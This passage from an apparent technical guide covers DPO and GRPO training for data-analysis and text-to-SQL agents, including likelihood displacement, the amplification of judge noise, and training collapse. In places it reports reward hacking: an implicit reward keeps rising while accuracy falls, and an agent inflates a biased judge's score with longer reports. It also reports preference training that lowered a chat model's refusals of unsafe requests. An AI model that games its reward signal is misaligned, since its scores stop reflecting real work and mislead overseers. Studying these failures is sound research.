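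It happens easily because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so training can always widen the gap by making the rejected run less likely. Xiong, Shi and colleagues point out that the rejected run's part of the update starts to dominate as that run becomes improbable.

Analysis code seems especially prone to this problem. The two plotting scripts, for example, differ only in whether they plot "revenue" or "units". The code before the column name is the same in both, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The code after the column name is also the same, but its context differs by one word. DPO trains the model to make this code more likely in one context and less likely in the other. Because the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the two updates interfere with each other.

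DPO can also make the column name itself wrong. Suppose the model gives "revenue" a probability of 60%, "units" 30% and "profit" 10%. DPO increases the raw score of "revenue" relative to "units", but the three words share the model's internal features, so the same update also changes the score of "profit". If it adds 1 to the score of "revenue", nothing to "units" and 3 to "profit", the probabilities become 41%, 8% and 51%. The loss has improved because "revenue" is now more than five times as likely as "units", up from twice as likely, but the model will usually plot profit.

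In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in real models by training three small ones on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

They saw more serious consequences when they used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The refusal rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to teach refusal. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. When DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, the probability of the preferred one fell too, and much of the lost probability moved to harmful answers.

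Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to outputs as good as the chosen one. There are many ways to write the same table operation, so an analysis agent could stop using the chosen script and still produce the same chart. A falling log-probability on chosen runs is therefore a warning sign rather than proof of harm, and the team should sample new runs and check what the agent now does.

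### Which pairs cause it, and what helps

Pal and colleagues (2024) had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes to the text turn one output into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this on general chat data and found that edit distance did not predict displacement, but their own measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, did. The score uses the vectors with which the model represents the text at each token. Let S⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen output and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one. The score is the inner product of S⁺ and S⁻ minus the squared length of S⁺. A higher score means that the model represents the two outputs more similarly. In their tests on subsets of 512 pairs, training on higher-scoring subsets consistently reduced the probability of the chosen outputs more.

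The finding on edit distance probably doesn't rule out displacement for the two plotting scripts. If S⁺ and S⁻ have equal lengths, the score can't exceed zero, and two nearly identical scripts would come very close to that maximum. The theory predicts that such pairs cause displacement in analysis code, but Razin and colleagues used chat data.

In the refusal experiment, filtering by a length-corrected version of this score reversed the damage, but the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. A team that pays people $90 per pair can't afford to discard 85% of the pairs afterwards, so it should calculate the score before buying labels. The score depends on which output wins, but it is easy to calculate for both possible outcomes. The filter also has a less obvious drawback for analysis agents, because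 a pair that differs in one column name may be the clearest available example of which column to use.

Another remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen run a high probability. The evidence is mixed. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the term prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering led to more refusals than the SFT term did. In Xiong, Shi and colleagues' mathematics agents, it made both runs in a pair more probable, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.9% to 81.7%. When they used a model that had received only 100 steps of SFT, the term raised accuracy after one round from 57.8% to 61.0%. It may therefore help mainly when the model has not yet learned the task well.

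A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, is easier to try. Xiong, Shi and colleagues found that their models lost the ability to reason after a few training steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, but rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked. A rate of 10⁻⁶ is not always too high, since ETO trained successfully with it on its own tasks.

### SQL with and without written reasoning

Some of the best evidence on DPO for data work comes from text-to-SQL, where a model translates a question about a database into a query. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on the Bird benchmark. They began with SFT on 9,428 questions, then sampled 16 answers per question and ran each query. An answer counted as correct if its query returned exactly the same result as the reference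 query. They paired one correct and one incorrect answer per question, trained with DPO and measured accuracy on 1,534 other questions.

They did all of this twice, once with models that wrote only the query and once with models that first wrote out their reasoning. The second group had learned to do this from worked solutions by GPT-4o-mini, which was given the correct query along with the question.

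| | Query only | Reasoning, then query |
|---|---|---|
| Models that got worse with DPO | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Change in accuracy from SFT to DPO | −1.3 to +0.8 points | +0.8 to +4.5 points |
| Average change | −0.2 points | +2.6 points |
| Queries that fail to run, before and after DPO (Qwen2.5-7B) | 2.0% and 19.6% | 7.6% and 5.1% |
| Query length in characters, before and after DPO (Qwen2.5-7B) | 173 and 219 | 178 and 182 |

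The changes in accuracy without reasoning are small enough to be chance, so DPO doesn't seem to have helped there on average. The rise in broken queries is much too large to be chance. As training continued, the model's accuracy on sampled answers peaked and then fell, while the implicit reward it gave those answers kept rising. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, another name for reward exploitation. Yet they report nearly the same accuracy for this model before and after DPO (58.8% and 59.0%). Either most of the broken queries would have been wrong anyway, or the two sets of figures come from different checkpoints or sampling settings.

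Adjusting the algorithm didn't help much. With queries only, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than with SFT alone, whether β was 0.05 or 0.2. Adding an SFT term brought its accuracy to 60.0%, and KTO, a related method that doesn't need pairs, brought it to 59.8%.

Reasoning helps, but less than some of the figures suggest. Five of the ten models were less accurate after SFT with written reasoning than after SFT without it, so part of DPO's gain only made up for that loss. Compared with SFT on queries alone, which is a fairer baseline, the full procedure with reasoning and DPO improved accuracy by 0.7 to 4.3 points, and by 2.7 on average. When a much weaker model wrote the worked solutions, DPO added 18.2 points, but this only brought Qwen2.5-7B to 59.1%, about the same as after SFT on queries alone. The researchers also chose their SFT checkpoints using the same 1,534 questions on which they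 reported results, which may have inflated the results slightly.

One possible explanation, consistent with the theory of displacement, is that reasoning gives the model more differences by which to tell two answers apart. The worked solutions averaged 404 tokens and the reference queries 44. Two pieces of reasoning that lead to different queries usually differ in many places, whereas the queries alone may differ in a single word. Liu and colleagues' own explanation is that reasoning makes the model better at judging its answers. Even with reasoning, DPO remained weak on wrong-column errors, the kind of mistake in the plotting example. It corrected 10 of 62 with reasoning and 7 of 68 without it.

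These models wrote one query and never saw the result, so they were not agents. Most analysis agents already write some reasoning before each piece of code, so they are closer to the version that worked. The risk is greater for a team that removes the reasoning to save tokens or trains on code alone.

*Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) uses DPO to teach a model when to write out its reasoning. For each question, it compares how many of 16 answers with reasoning and 16 without are correct. If more are correct with reasoning, the chosen answer is a correct one with reasoning and the rejected answer is a wrong one without. If all 16 answers without reasoning are correct, one of them is chosen, even over a correct answer with reasoning. It drops questions on which every answer was wrong.

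### Old pairs, long runs and wrong labels

Pairs become less useful as the model changes. Once an agent has stopped drawing pie charts of monthly revenue, pairs that reject such charts teach it little, though training on them may still shift its probabilities. The usual remedy is to sample new runs from the current model after each round. Gemma's score on GSM8K rose from 77.5% after SFT to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% over Xiong, Shi and colleagues' three rounds. Each round also used new questions, so the fresh runs may not account for all of the gain. A third of the samples in the full method came from the previous round's model, and this mixture beat sampling from the current model alone.

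Resampling is easy when a program checks the answers, but human labels for new pairs cost as much as the first set. A team could use a judge model to label new pairs between rounds and save its human labels for checking that judge.

Differences in length can distort DPO training because the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens. Suppose the chosen run has 400 tokens and the rejected run has 1,200, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.02. The chosen run's total falls by 8 and the rejected run's by 24. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.18, although the model has learned nothing about the task. If the chosen runs are mostly the longer ones, the model may instead learn to write more.

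Averaging over tokens would remove the effect in this example. DMPO makes a similar adjustment, which *SDPO* says the DMPO paper never justified. There is less evidence for these corrections than for resampling. A simpler precaution is to pair runs of similar length where possible and track output length during training. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model whose queries grew by 27% was also the one that began to produce broken SQL.

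Wrong labels do damage out of proportion to their number, because DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward of the chosen run minus that of the rejected run. Suppose the model already favours the better run by 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, but if the labels are swapped, m is −2 and the weight is 0.88. The mislabelled pair has about seven times the weight of the correct one, and this ratio grows as the model improves.

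Automatic checks also mark some correct queries as wrong and some wrong queries as correct. Liu and colleagues ran many queries in parallel to save time, and some correct ones timed out and were counted as wrong. On Spider, an older benchmark with much smaller databases, a wrong query can return the right result by chance. Larger test databases make this rarer. Queries that time out should be rerun or left out rather than marked as wrong.

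Step-level scores are noisy as well. IPR averages only five attempts per step, and its threshold for a meaningful difference on its SQL task was 0.1. If rewards were all or nothing and two steps each led to success half the time, the agent's step would appear worse by more than that threshold in about 38% of comparisons. IPR's second condition, that the agent's run must also end with a lower reward, removes some of these false alarms. More attempts per step would remove more but take more computing time. A higher threshold would also remove more, but it would leave fewer pairs.

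## Training on groups of runs with GRPO

DPO can train on stored pairs, but GRPO needs new runs from the current model, so the interpreter and the scorer must keep working throughout training.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics problems, adapting it from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO compares each output's reward with a forecast from a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of the forecast, which saves a lot of memory. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often needs far more samples per task, because it calculates a run's advantage only by comparison with the other runs in its group.

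### The objective term by term

For each task, the model produces G runs, and run i gets a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over tasks:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₖ { min[ ρᵢₖ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₖ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β Kᵢₖ }

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens the model wrote in run i, and k indexes those tokens. The formula averages over the tokens in each run, then over the runs, so a short run has as much weight as a long one.

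The probability ratio ρ is the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that produced the run. If a token's probability was 0.10 when the run was produced and is now 0.11, the ratio is 1.1. Training tends to raise the ratio when the advantage is positive and lower it when the advantage is negative.

Clipping limits how far this can go. With ε at 0.2, raising that token's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only up to 0.12 in an above-average run, and lowering it helps only down to 0.08 in a below-average run. Because the objective takes the "min" of the clipped and unclipped terms, the full penalty still applies if the token's probability has risen to 0.15 in a below-average run. Clipping matters when a team makes several updates from the same runs so that it can execute fewer of them. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch,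 so every ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

K estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model for one token. It equals π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1, where π₀ and π are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the policy. K is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the policy has halved a token's probability, K is 2 − 0.693 − 1, or 0.307. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, which makes the penalty, βK, about 0.012.

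Some teams leave this penalty out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that it is useful with a learned reward model, whose scores become less accurate as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. A rule that checks the final answer doesn't have this problem, so they drop the penalty and save the memory that the reference model would need. A judge model that scores charts could well have the same problem, so it is probably better to keep some penalty when training an analysis agent with such a judge.

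### Scores, not rankings

Suppose the agent attempts the shop manager's question four times. Each attempt's reward is 0.5 × answer + 0.25 × code + 0.25 × chart, with each part scored from 0 to 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues chose these weights for their chart model.

| Run | Answer | Code | Chart | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, plain chart | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.33 |
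| Wrong answer, attractive chart | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.08 |
| Half-right answer, code that runs but misreads the request | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.08 |
| Code crashes, no answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.49 |

The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.30. The run with the wrong answer and the attractive chart gets a little reinforcement because it is just above average. If the first run had crashed too, the same wrong answer would have had an advantage of 1.00. A positive advantage therefore means only that a run scored above its group's average.

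GRPO standardises numerical rewards, so the sizes of the gaps between them affect the advantages. If both middle runs had scored 0.84 instead of 0.475, the ranking would be the same, but their advantages would rise from 0.08 to 0.57. Rahman, Islam and colleagues describe GRPO as "ranking" several outputs, much as the October 2025 survey does, although their own formula standardises the rewards.

GRPO is a preference method only if its rewards express preferences. People may assume it always is one because *DeepSeekMath* remarks that comparing outputs within a group suits reward models, since these are typically trained on comparisons. But a reward model is only one possible source of rewards.

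### One update for an analysis agent

As with DPO, training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model. Before SFT, it fixed only 11% of the software faults in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it kept writing commands in the wrong format. They ran it ten times on each training task and did SFT on the 6,548 runs that passed the tests, masking turns that had caused format errors. This raised the score to 20%, and training with a variant of GRPO then raised it to 39%.

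Each update begins with a batch of tasks and several runs per task. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, but agents' runs take more compute, and Golubev and colleagues sampled ten. Each run needs its own sandbox, an isolated interpreter with a fresh copy of the data, so that one run can't overwrite the sales table while another is reading it. Golubev and colleagues also ran each task's tests 50 times beforehand and removed tasks whose results varied.

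Scoring comes after execution. In Rahman, Islam and colleagues' system, an output in the wrong format gets zero. If the format is right, a language model scores the answer and checks whether the code matches the request, a sandbox tests whether the code runs, and a vision-language model scores the chart. Their model writes one answer and one script in a single turn, but the same scoring could be applied to a longer run.

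The training script then computes the advantages and, as in DPO, masks the tool output. *SciWalker* (2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter model on multi-step scientific coding problems, includes only the model's own tokens in the loss. Masking is better justified here than in DPO, where the masked loss is exact only if the code determines its output. GRPO follows the gradient of the run's log-probability, and the interpreter contributes nothing to that gradient, even if its output is random, because it doesn't depend on the model's weights. A lucky split of the shop's customers can still earn a run an undeserved reward, but luck varies from group to group, so these errors tend to average out.

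In its standard form, GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage. In the table's first run, the turn that removed duplicates, a clumsy detour and the final answer all get 1.33. In the run that crashed, a good cleaning step gets −1.49. Steps that appear in every run are less affected. If all four runs begin with the same line that loads the file, their advantages add up to zero and the line's probability hardly changes. The advantages cancel fully only if the runs are equally long, because dividing each run's loss by its length gives tokens in shorter runs more weight.

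More precise ways of assigning credit need extra structure. *SciWalker* gives each step its own reward and compares it with the rewards for the same step in the other runs. This is possible because every problem comes with a fixed sequence of steps and tests for each one. Without a fixed sequence, the third turn of an analysis might clean data in one run and draw a chart in another, so there is often no equivalent step to compare.

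*Mixture-of-Minds* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) divides the work on table questions among three models, one to plan, one to write code and one to answer, and trains each with GRPO on a separate reward. The planner's reward depends mostly on how closely its wording matches a plan that previously led to a correct answer. A coding error therefore doesn't lower the planner's reward, but a good plan in different words would score badly.

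Finally, the optimiser changes the model's weights, and the new model produces the next batch of runs.

### How division magnifies a judge's noise

Suppose the agent tries a harder question four times and gets it wrong each time. The code runs every time, and the judge gives three of the charts 0.80 and the fourth 0.84, perhaps because its colours are slightly nicer. The rewards are 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46.

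The mean is 0.4525 and the standard deviation only 0.0043. Dividing by such a small number gives the run with the slightly prettier chart an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four, and the others −0.58. The correct answer in the earlier group got 1.33, so GRPO reinforces the run with the prettier chart more strongly. The advantage applies to the whole run, so GRPO also reinforces its wrong answer.

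The 0.04 difference in the judge's score corresponds to 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is less than a third of GPT-5's average error on VisJudge-Bench, so it could easily be noise.

This happens because the squared advantages in a group always add up to the number of runs, unless all the rewards are equal. If four runs are equally good but the judge's scores vary at random by a thousandth of a point, the advantages are as large as if the scores had varied by a tenth.

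Right-or-wrong rewards limit the problem. If all four answers in a group are wrong, they get identical rewards, so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect. In a group of eight runs, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33. Much of the research on GRPO uses mathematics problems with this kind of reward, so it probably understates the risk for an agent whose charts and reports get decimal scores from a judge.

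The exact size of the effect depends on the code. *SciWalker* uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G and would reduce an advantage of 1.73 to 1.50. Most implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant, such as 0.05, would help more because it would cut the prettier chart's advantage to 0.14 but the correct answer's only to 1.14. A team would still have to test how the larger constant affects training.

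### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", is a modification by Liu, Chen and colleagues that removes the division by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.40 and the prettier chart 0.0075, about 53 times less. Judge noise still affects every group, but only in proportion to the size of the noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that, apart from a constant factor, this advantage is the same as in RLOO, an older method that compares each run's reward with the average of the other runs.

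Dr. GRPO also removes the division by each run's length. Suppose two failed runs, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, both have an advantage of −1. Standard GRPO penalises each token by 0.001 in the shorter run and by 0.00025 in the longer one, so it favours longer runs when the model fails. When the model answers correctly, it favours shorter ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With Dr. GRPO, incorrect answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about the same, which supports the change to the length term. The comparison provides little evidence about judge noise, because the rewards were all 0 or 1 and both terms were changed at once.

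The other argument for dropping the standard deviation is that dividing by it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard tasks. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), these tasks get larger advantages than tasks the model solves half the time. This is true of individual runs with the rarer outcome. If seven of eight runs succeed, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas in an even split every run gets 1 or −1.

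With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO pushes the model towards the average correct run and away from the average incorrect one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of this push equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.50 when the runs split evenly between right and wrong and 0.33 when they split seven to one. Under Dr. GRPO, the strength equals the variance, which is 0.25 and 0.11 for the same splits. An evenly split task therefore counts about 1.5 times as much as a seven-to-one task under GRPO, and about 2.3 times as much under Dr. GRPO.

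DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation) is the variant that Golubev and colleagues used. They describe four changes:

- **A higher upper clipping limit.** A rare token can gain very little under the usual limit: with ε at 0.2, a probability of 0.010 can rise only to 0.012. A higher limit gives unusual choices more room to grow, which helps to keep the model's runs varied.
- **Dynamic sampling.** DAPO discards runs whose advantage is zero, so that they don't take up space in the batch.
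- **A penalty for very long outputs.** DAPO counts tokens, but Golubev and colleagues counted turns. If the penalty started at 20 turns and the limit were 40, a 30-turn run would lose 0.5.
- **Averaging over all tokens in the batch.** Every token gets equal weight, so long runs have more influence than short ones.

None of these solves the problem with the prettier chart. Golubev and colleagues still divide by the standard deviation, and dynamic sampling keeps the group because its advantages aren't zero. A team that uses a judge could discard groups whose rewards differ by less than the judge's usual error, though this would waste the computation spent on those runs. If every run in a group fails but some are too long, the length penalty even creates a difference in reward where there was none, and the shorter failures get positive advantages.

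*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that DAPO's token averaging is now the standard GRPO loss in common training packages, including TRL. Teams may therefore be using part of DAPO without knowing it, so it is worth checking the package's loss function before comparing results with a paper's.

### Two runs per task and the link to DPO

The smallest GRPO group has two runs. If one succeeds and the other fails, their advantages are 1 and −1, so training makes the successful run more likely and the failed run less likely, much as DPO would. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *It Takes Two* that GRPO is a form of DPO that generates its own pairs. They think large groups help mainly by providing contrasts between good and bad runs, and less by making the average reward accurate.

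They tested this on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, comparing groups of two runs with groups of 16. Groups of two achieved 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the runs and 21% of the training time. Results were less even on some benchmarks. One model's chance of solving a problem from the AIME 2025 competition at least once in 32 attempts was 47% with groups of two and 56% with groups of 16.

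Small groups also produce more ties. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, a group of two runs contains both a success and a failure in only 18% of cases, compared with 81% for a group of 16. Wu and colleagues suggest sampling again when a pair ties.

Using two runs per group would reduce the expense of running code for analysis agents, but Wu and colleagues tested it only with right-or-wrong rewards and leave continuous ones to future work. When a judge gives the two runs decimal scores, any difference between them produces advantages of 1 and −1, so a pair scoring 0.46 and 0.45 has the same effect as a pair scoring 0.85 and 0. This is the one case in which GRPO learns only from the ranking, and it offers no protection from a noisy judge.

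Other papers disagree about how close GRPO and DPO are. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that for whole runs with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, both methods push the model from worse runs towards better ones and differ only in how much weight they give each pair of runs. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO. In its example, two outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have advantages 2.0 apart when they are the whole group. Adding two worse outputs to the group shrinks the gap to about 0.9. In DPO, the weight of a pair does not depend on other outputs.

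These results are compatible, but calling the methods equivalent understates how much the weights matter. DPO adjusts a pair's weight as the model learns to separate its two outputs, and GRPO does not. Wu and colleagues compared two group sizes for GRPO but did not compare GRPO with DPO, so their experiment doesn't show that the two methods produce equally good models.

### Choosing between DPO and GRPO

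No published study seems to compare DPO and GRPO directly on multi-turn data analysis or table questions. Zhou and colleagues compare their table system with models trained by GRPO and DAPO, but not with any trained by DPO. Comparing results across separate studies is unreliable because the models, tasks and rewards differ. For now, a team has to choose between the two methods based on its data and budget.

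DPO is usually the better choice when the data comes from people. If a team has paid data scientists to compare 1,000 pairs of runs, it can train on those pairs directly with DPO. To use them with GRPO, the team must first turn them into a scorer, for example by tuning a judge model, and 1,000 pairs may not be enough for a good judge. GRPO is the more natural choice when a program can check the results, because it then needs only tasks and no stored outputs. GRPO can also use the size of the difference between scores, while a pair records only which output won, a limitation that *GIFT* (2025) points out.

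Running code can take too long for GRPO to be practical. *SciWalker*'s training used 150 updates with 32 problems each and eight runs per problem, or 38,400 runs. At five minutes per run, an analysis agent would need 3,200 hours of execution, or 50 hours on 64 parallel sandboxes. Training would take longer still if each update had to wait for the slowest run in its batch. Training with DPO on 1,000 stored pairs requires only the 2,000 runs that produced them.

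However, DPO takes little compute only if the team reuses its preference pairs. Xiong, Shi and colleagues needed roughly 1.8 million runs for three rounds of DPO on their mathematics agents.

Fresh samples seem to matter more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers sampled either from the initial SFT model or from the model as it was being trained. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one trained on fresh answers was clearly ahead later. The experiment didn't use DPO, but the same reasoning applies to stored preference pairs, so a short round of DPO should lose little by using old runs, and a long one should resample.

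A noisy judge harms both methods. DPO trains on the same wrong labels in every pass through the data and gives them extra weight, but a team can check and filter the pairs before training. In GRPO, the model learns from scores that nobody has seen first. Random errors in those scores partly cancel out across batches, but a consistent bias doesn't. If the judge scores long reports higher, the agent can keep raising its score by writing longer ones, whereas DPO can reward only the differences present in its stored pairs. If nobody has checked the judge against human choices, DPO on filtered pairs is probably the safer place to start.

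## Why GRPO training collapses over many turns, and what prevents it

GRPO training can improve an agent for a hundred updates or more and then ruin it. In a collapse, the average reward falls and doesn't recover, and the agent may stop writing usable code. The most direct evidence from data analysis comes from Qiao and colleagues, whose DataMind often collapsed until they found a training recipe that kept it stable.

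### What kept DataMind stable

They trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, on questions about spreadsheets and databases. Each run could last up to ten turns, and each group had four runs. Their SFT data was 11,707 example runs from a stronger model. The table shows average results for the 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks: DABench, TableBench and Bird.

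| Training | Correct in one attempt (%) | Correct at least once in three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| SFT only | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 63.4 | 75.5 |
| SFT, then both losses together | 68.1 | 79.1 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT, and ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards added less than a point. Reinforcement learning collapsed easily, both on its own and after SFT, so the researchers ran many trials and used a validation set to pick a good checkpoint. The table therefore makes both strategies look more reliable than they were.

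The version that worked best kept an SFT loss throughout reinforcement learning:

loss = γ × SFT loss + (1 − γ) × DAPO loss

The weight γ started at 0.9 and fell gradually to 0.05. Qiao and colleagues had compared several settings in earlier trials without an initial SFT stage, and only a falling γ kept training stable. With γ at 0, the reward declined almost from the start. With γ fixed at 0.2, it rose with large swings and then collapsed. With γ fixed at a high value, it rose briefly and then declined, and the model's entropy dropped sharply. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a sharp drop means its runs become more alike.

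Qiao and colleagues attribute the first failure to the small model's weak reasoning and the mix of file formats and programming languages. Their DAPO loss also has no KL penalty, so with γ at 0 nothing kept the model close to its starting point.

The SFT loss also helps when a group provides no useful comparison. DataMind drops a group from the DAPO loss if all its answers are right or all are wrong, but it still trains on the example run for that question. DataMind applies this rule based on whether the answers are correct, not on whether their rewards are equal. Rewards can differ even when every answer is wrong, because a wrong answer scores 0 in the correct format and −0.1 in the wrong one. If three wrong runs scored 0 and a fourth scored −0.1, standard GRPO would give the first three an advantage of 0.58 and reinforce them, whereas DataMind would drop the group from the DAPO loss.

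DataMind also removes runs with void turns from the loss. A void turn produces neither valid code nor an answer, for example because the model stops halfway through a code block. According to Qiao and colleagues, unfamiliar tool output and accumulating errors make such turns more likely, and training on them makes the problem worse. But their comparison of training strategies does not include a version without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

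Anyone who copies the filter also has to decide whether a removed run still counts towards the group's average. Suppose one run succeeds, two fail normally and one fails with a void turn. If all four count, the successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and each normal failure has −0.58. Leaving out the void run changes these to 1.41 and −0.71, which keeps the advantages of the remaining runs balanced around zero.

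The execution environment can also destabilise training. If a sandbox runs out of memory, a good run may fail and get a low reward. DataMind isolates each run, limits its processor time and memory, and staggers code execution so that the runs don't all open large files at once. To save memory, it also stores the text of earlier code instead of its variables, and reruns all of that code each turn before running the new code.

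This is a reasonable trade-off for short queries, but a ten-turn run executes 55 pieces of code instead of ten. Rerunning can also change the results. If the agent in the sales example splits its customers at random without fixing the seed, it gets a different split each time the code runs, and the AUC it read in turn four may no longer match the model it describes in turn eight.

Most of the other evidence on collapse comes from agents that search for documents, play games or use websites. Like analysis agents, they work over several turns, read text they didn't write and often get one score at the end. Experiments on these agents are a good guide to what to measure, but a remedy that works for a search agent may not work for one that fits models and draws charts.

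### A collapse as it appears in the log

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports a particularly clear collapse in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The agent had up to three turns and could open documents before answering. It earned a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its answer matched the reference, but −2 if it broke the required format or answered without opening a document.

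| Update | Outputs that broke the format (%) | Answer score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 0.252 |
| 50 | 21.1 | 0.430 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 0.033 |
| 150 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

At update 200, the average score in the training log was exactly −2. Every run had received the penalty, so every advantage was zero and GRPO had nothing left to learn from. This matches the log, where the share of groups with zero advantage was 1 and the policy loss was 0.

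The log also showed an entropy of about 4,809. With a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, the entropy of one token can't exceed about 12, so it must be a sum over many tokens. It is equivalent to at least 400 tokens chosen completely at random, which fits the model's garbled output in several scripts.

Dou's conclusion that the model could not recover may be true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the log. The training objective also included a KL penalty and an entropy term, which still apply when the advantages are zero. Even with these terms, the model had not recovered by the end of the run, at least 50 updates after the format had broken down completely.

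Zero advantages explain why the model didn't recover, but something else must have caused the collapse. At update 50, about a fifth of outputs had the wrong format. Each group had two runs, so if the runs were independent, both would have been invalid in only about 4% of groups, and exactly one in about a third. In that third, the valid run would have had an advantage of 1 and the invalid run −1, which should have trained the model to keep to the format. Yet violations rose to 90% over the next 50 updates.

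Dou's remedy, CIGPO, gives a separate reward to each turn in which the agent reads a document. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the turn, and the reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. If a document raises the probability from 5% to 40%, the reward is log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08. Two runs with equally bad final answers can therefore receive different rewards.

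With CIGPO, the answer score reached 0.518 by update 200, and only 12.3% of outputs broke the format. Exact matches, however, peaked at 24.2% at update 100 and then fell to 15.0%. Dou trained each configuration only once, and both methods were unstable in preliminary runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The groups of two probably made the problem worse, because rewards in small groups often tie. CIGPO seems better suited to preventing this failure than to reversing it. By update 150, the model trained with GRPO had stopped opening documents, so CIGPO would have had no reading turns to reward.

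The same reward could be used to train an analysis agent on questions with a known answer, such as total summer revenue. It would be hard to use for reports, because the method needs a reference answer whose probability it can calculate.

### Removing void turns

SimpleTIR, a method for agents that solve mathematics problems with code, also removes runs with void turns. This filter is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With the filter, the agent succeeded in 76.2% of tasks. A strong baseline without it averaged 74.0% over three random seeds, but results varied by about eight points between seeds, so the two-point gain could easily be chance.

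The filter also doesn't directly penalize void turns, so the model has to learn the correct format from the runs that remain. If most runs contain void turns, few will remain, which is another reason to start with SFT. A team should also log the share of runs that the filter removes, since the reward on the remaining runs could look good while this share grows.

### When correct runs become less likely

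GRPO can suffer from a form of the likelihood displacement that affects DPO. Deng, Li and colleagues studied this in agents that answer questions with a search engine (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, 2025). They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. All four collapsed within 300 updates with standard GRPO.

In the training run described in most detail, correct runs became less likely well before the reward fell. At first, the reward rose while the probability of correct runs stayed flat. Between updates 60 and 120, that probability fell steadily while the reward kept rising, so a team monitoring only the reward would have missed about 60 updates of warning. The probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed.

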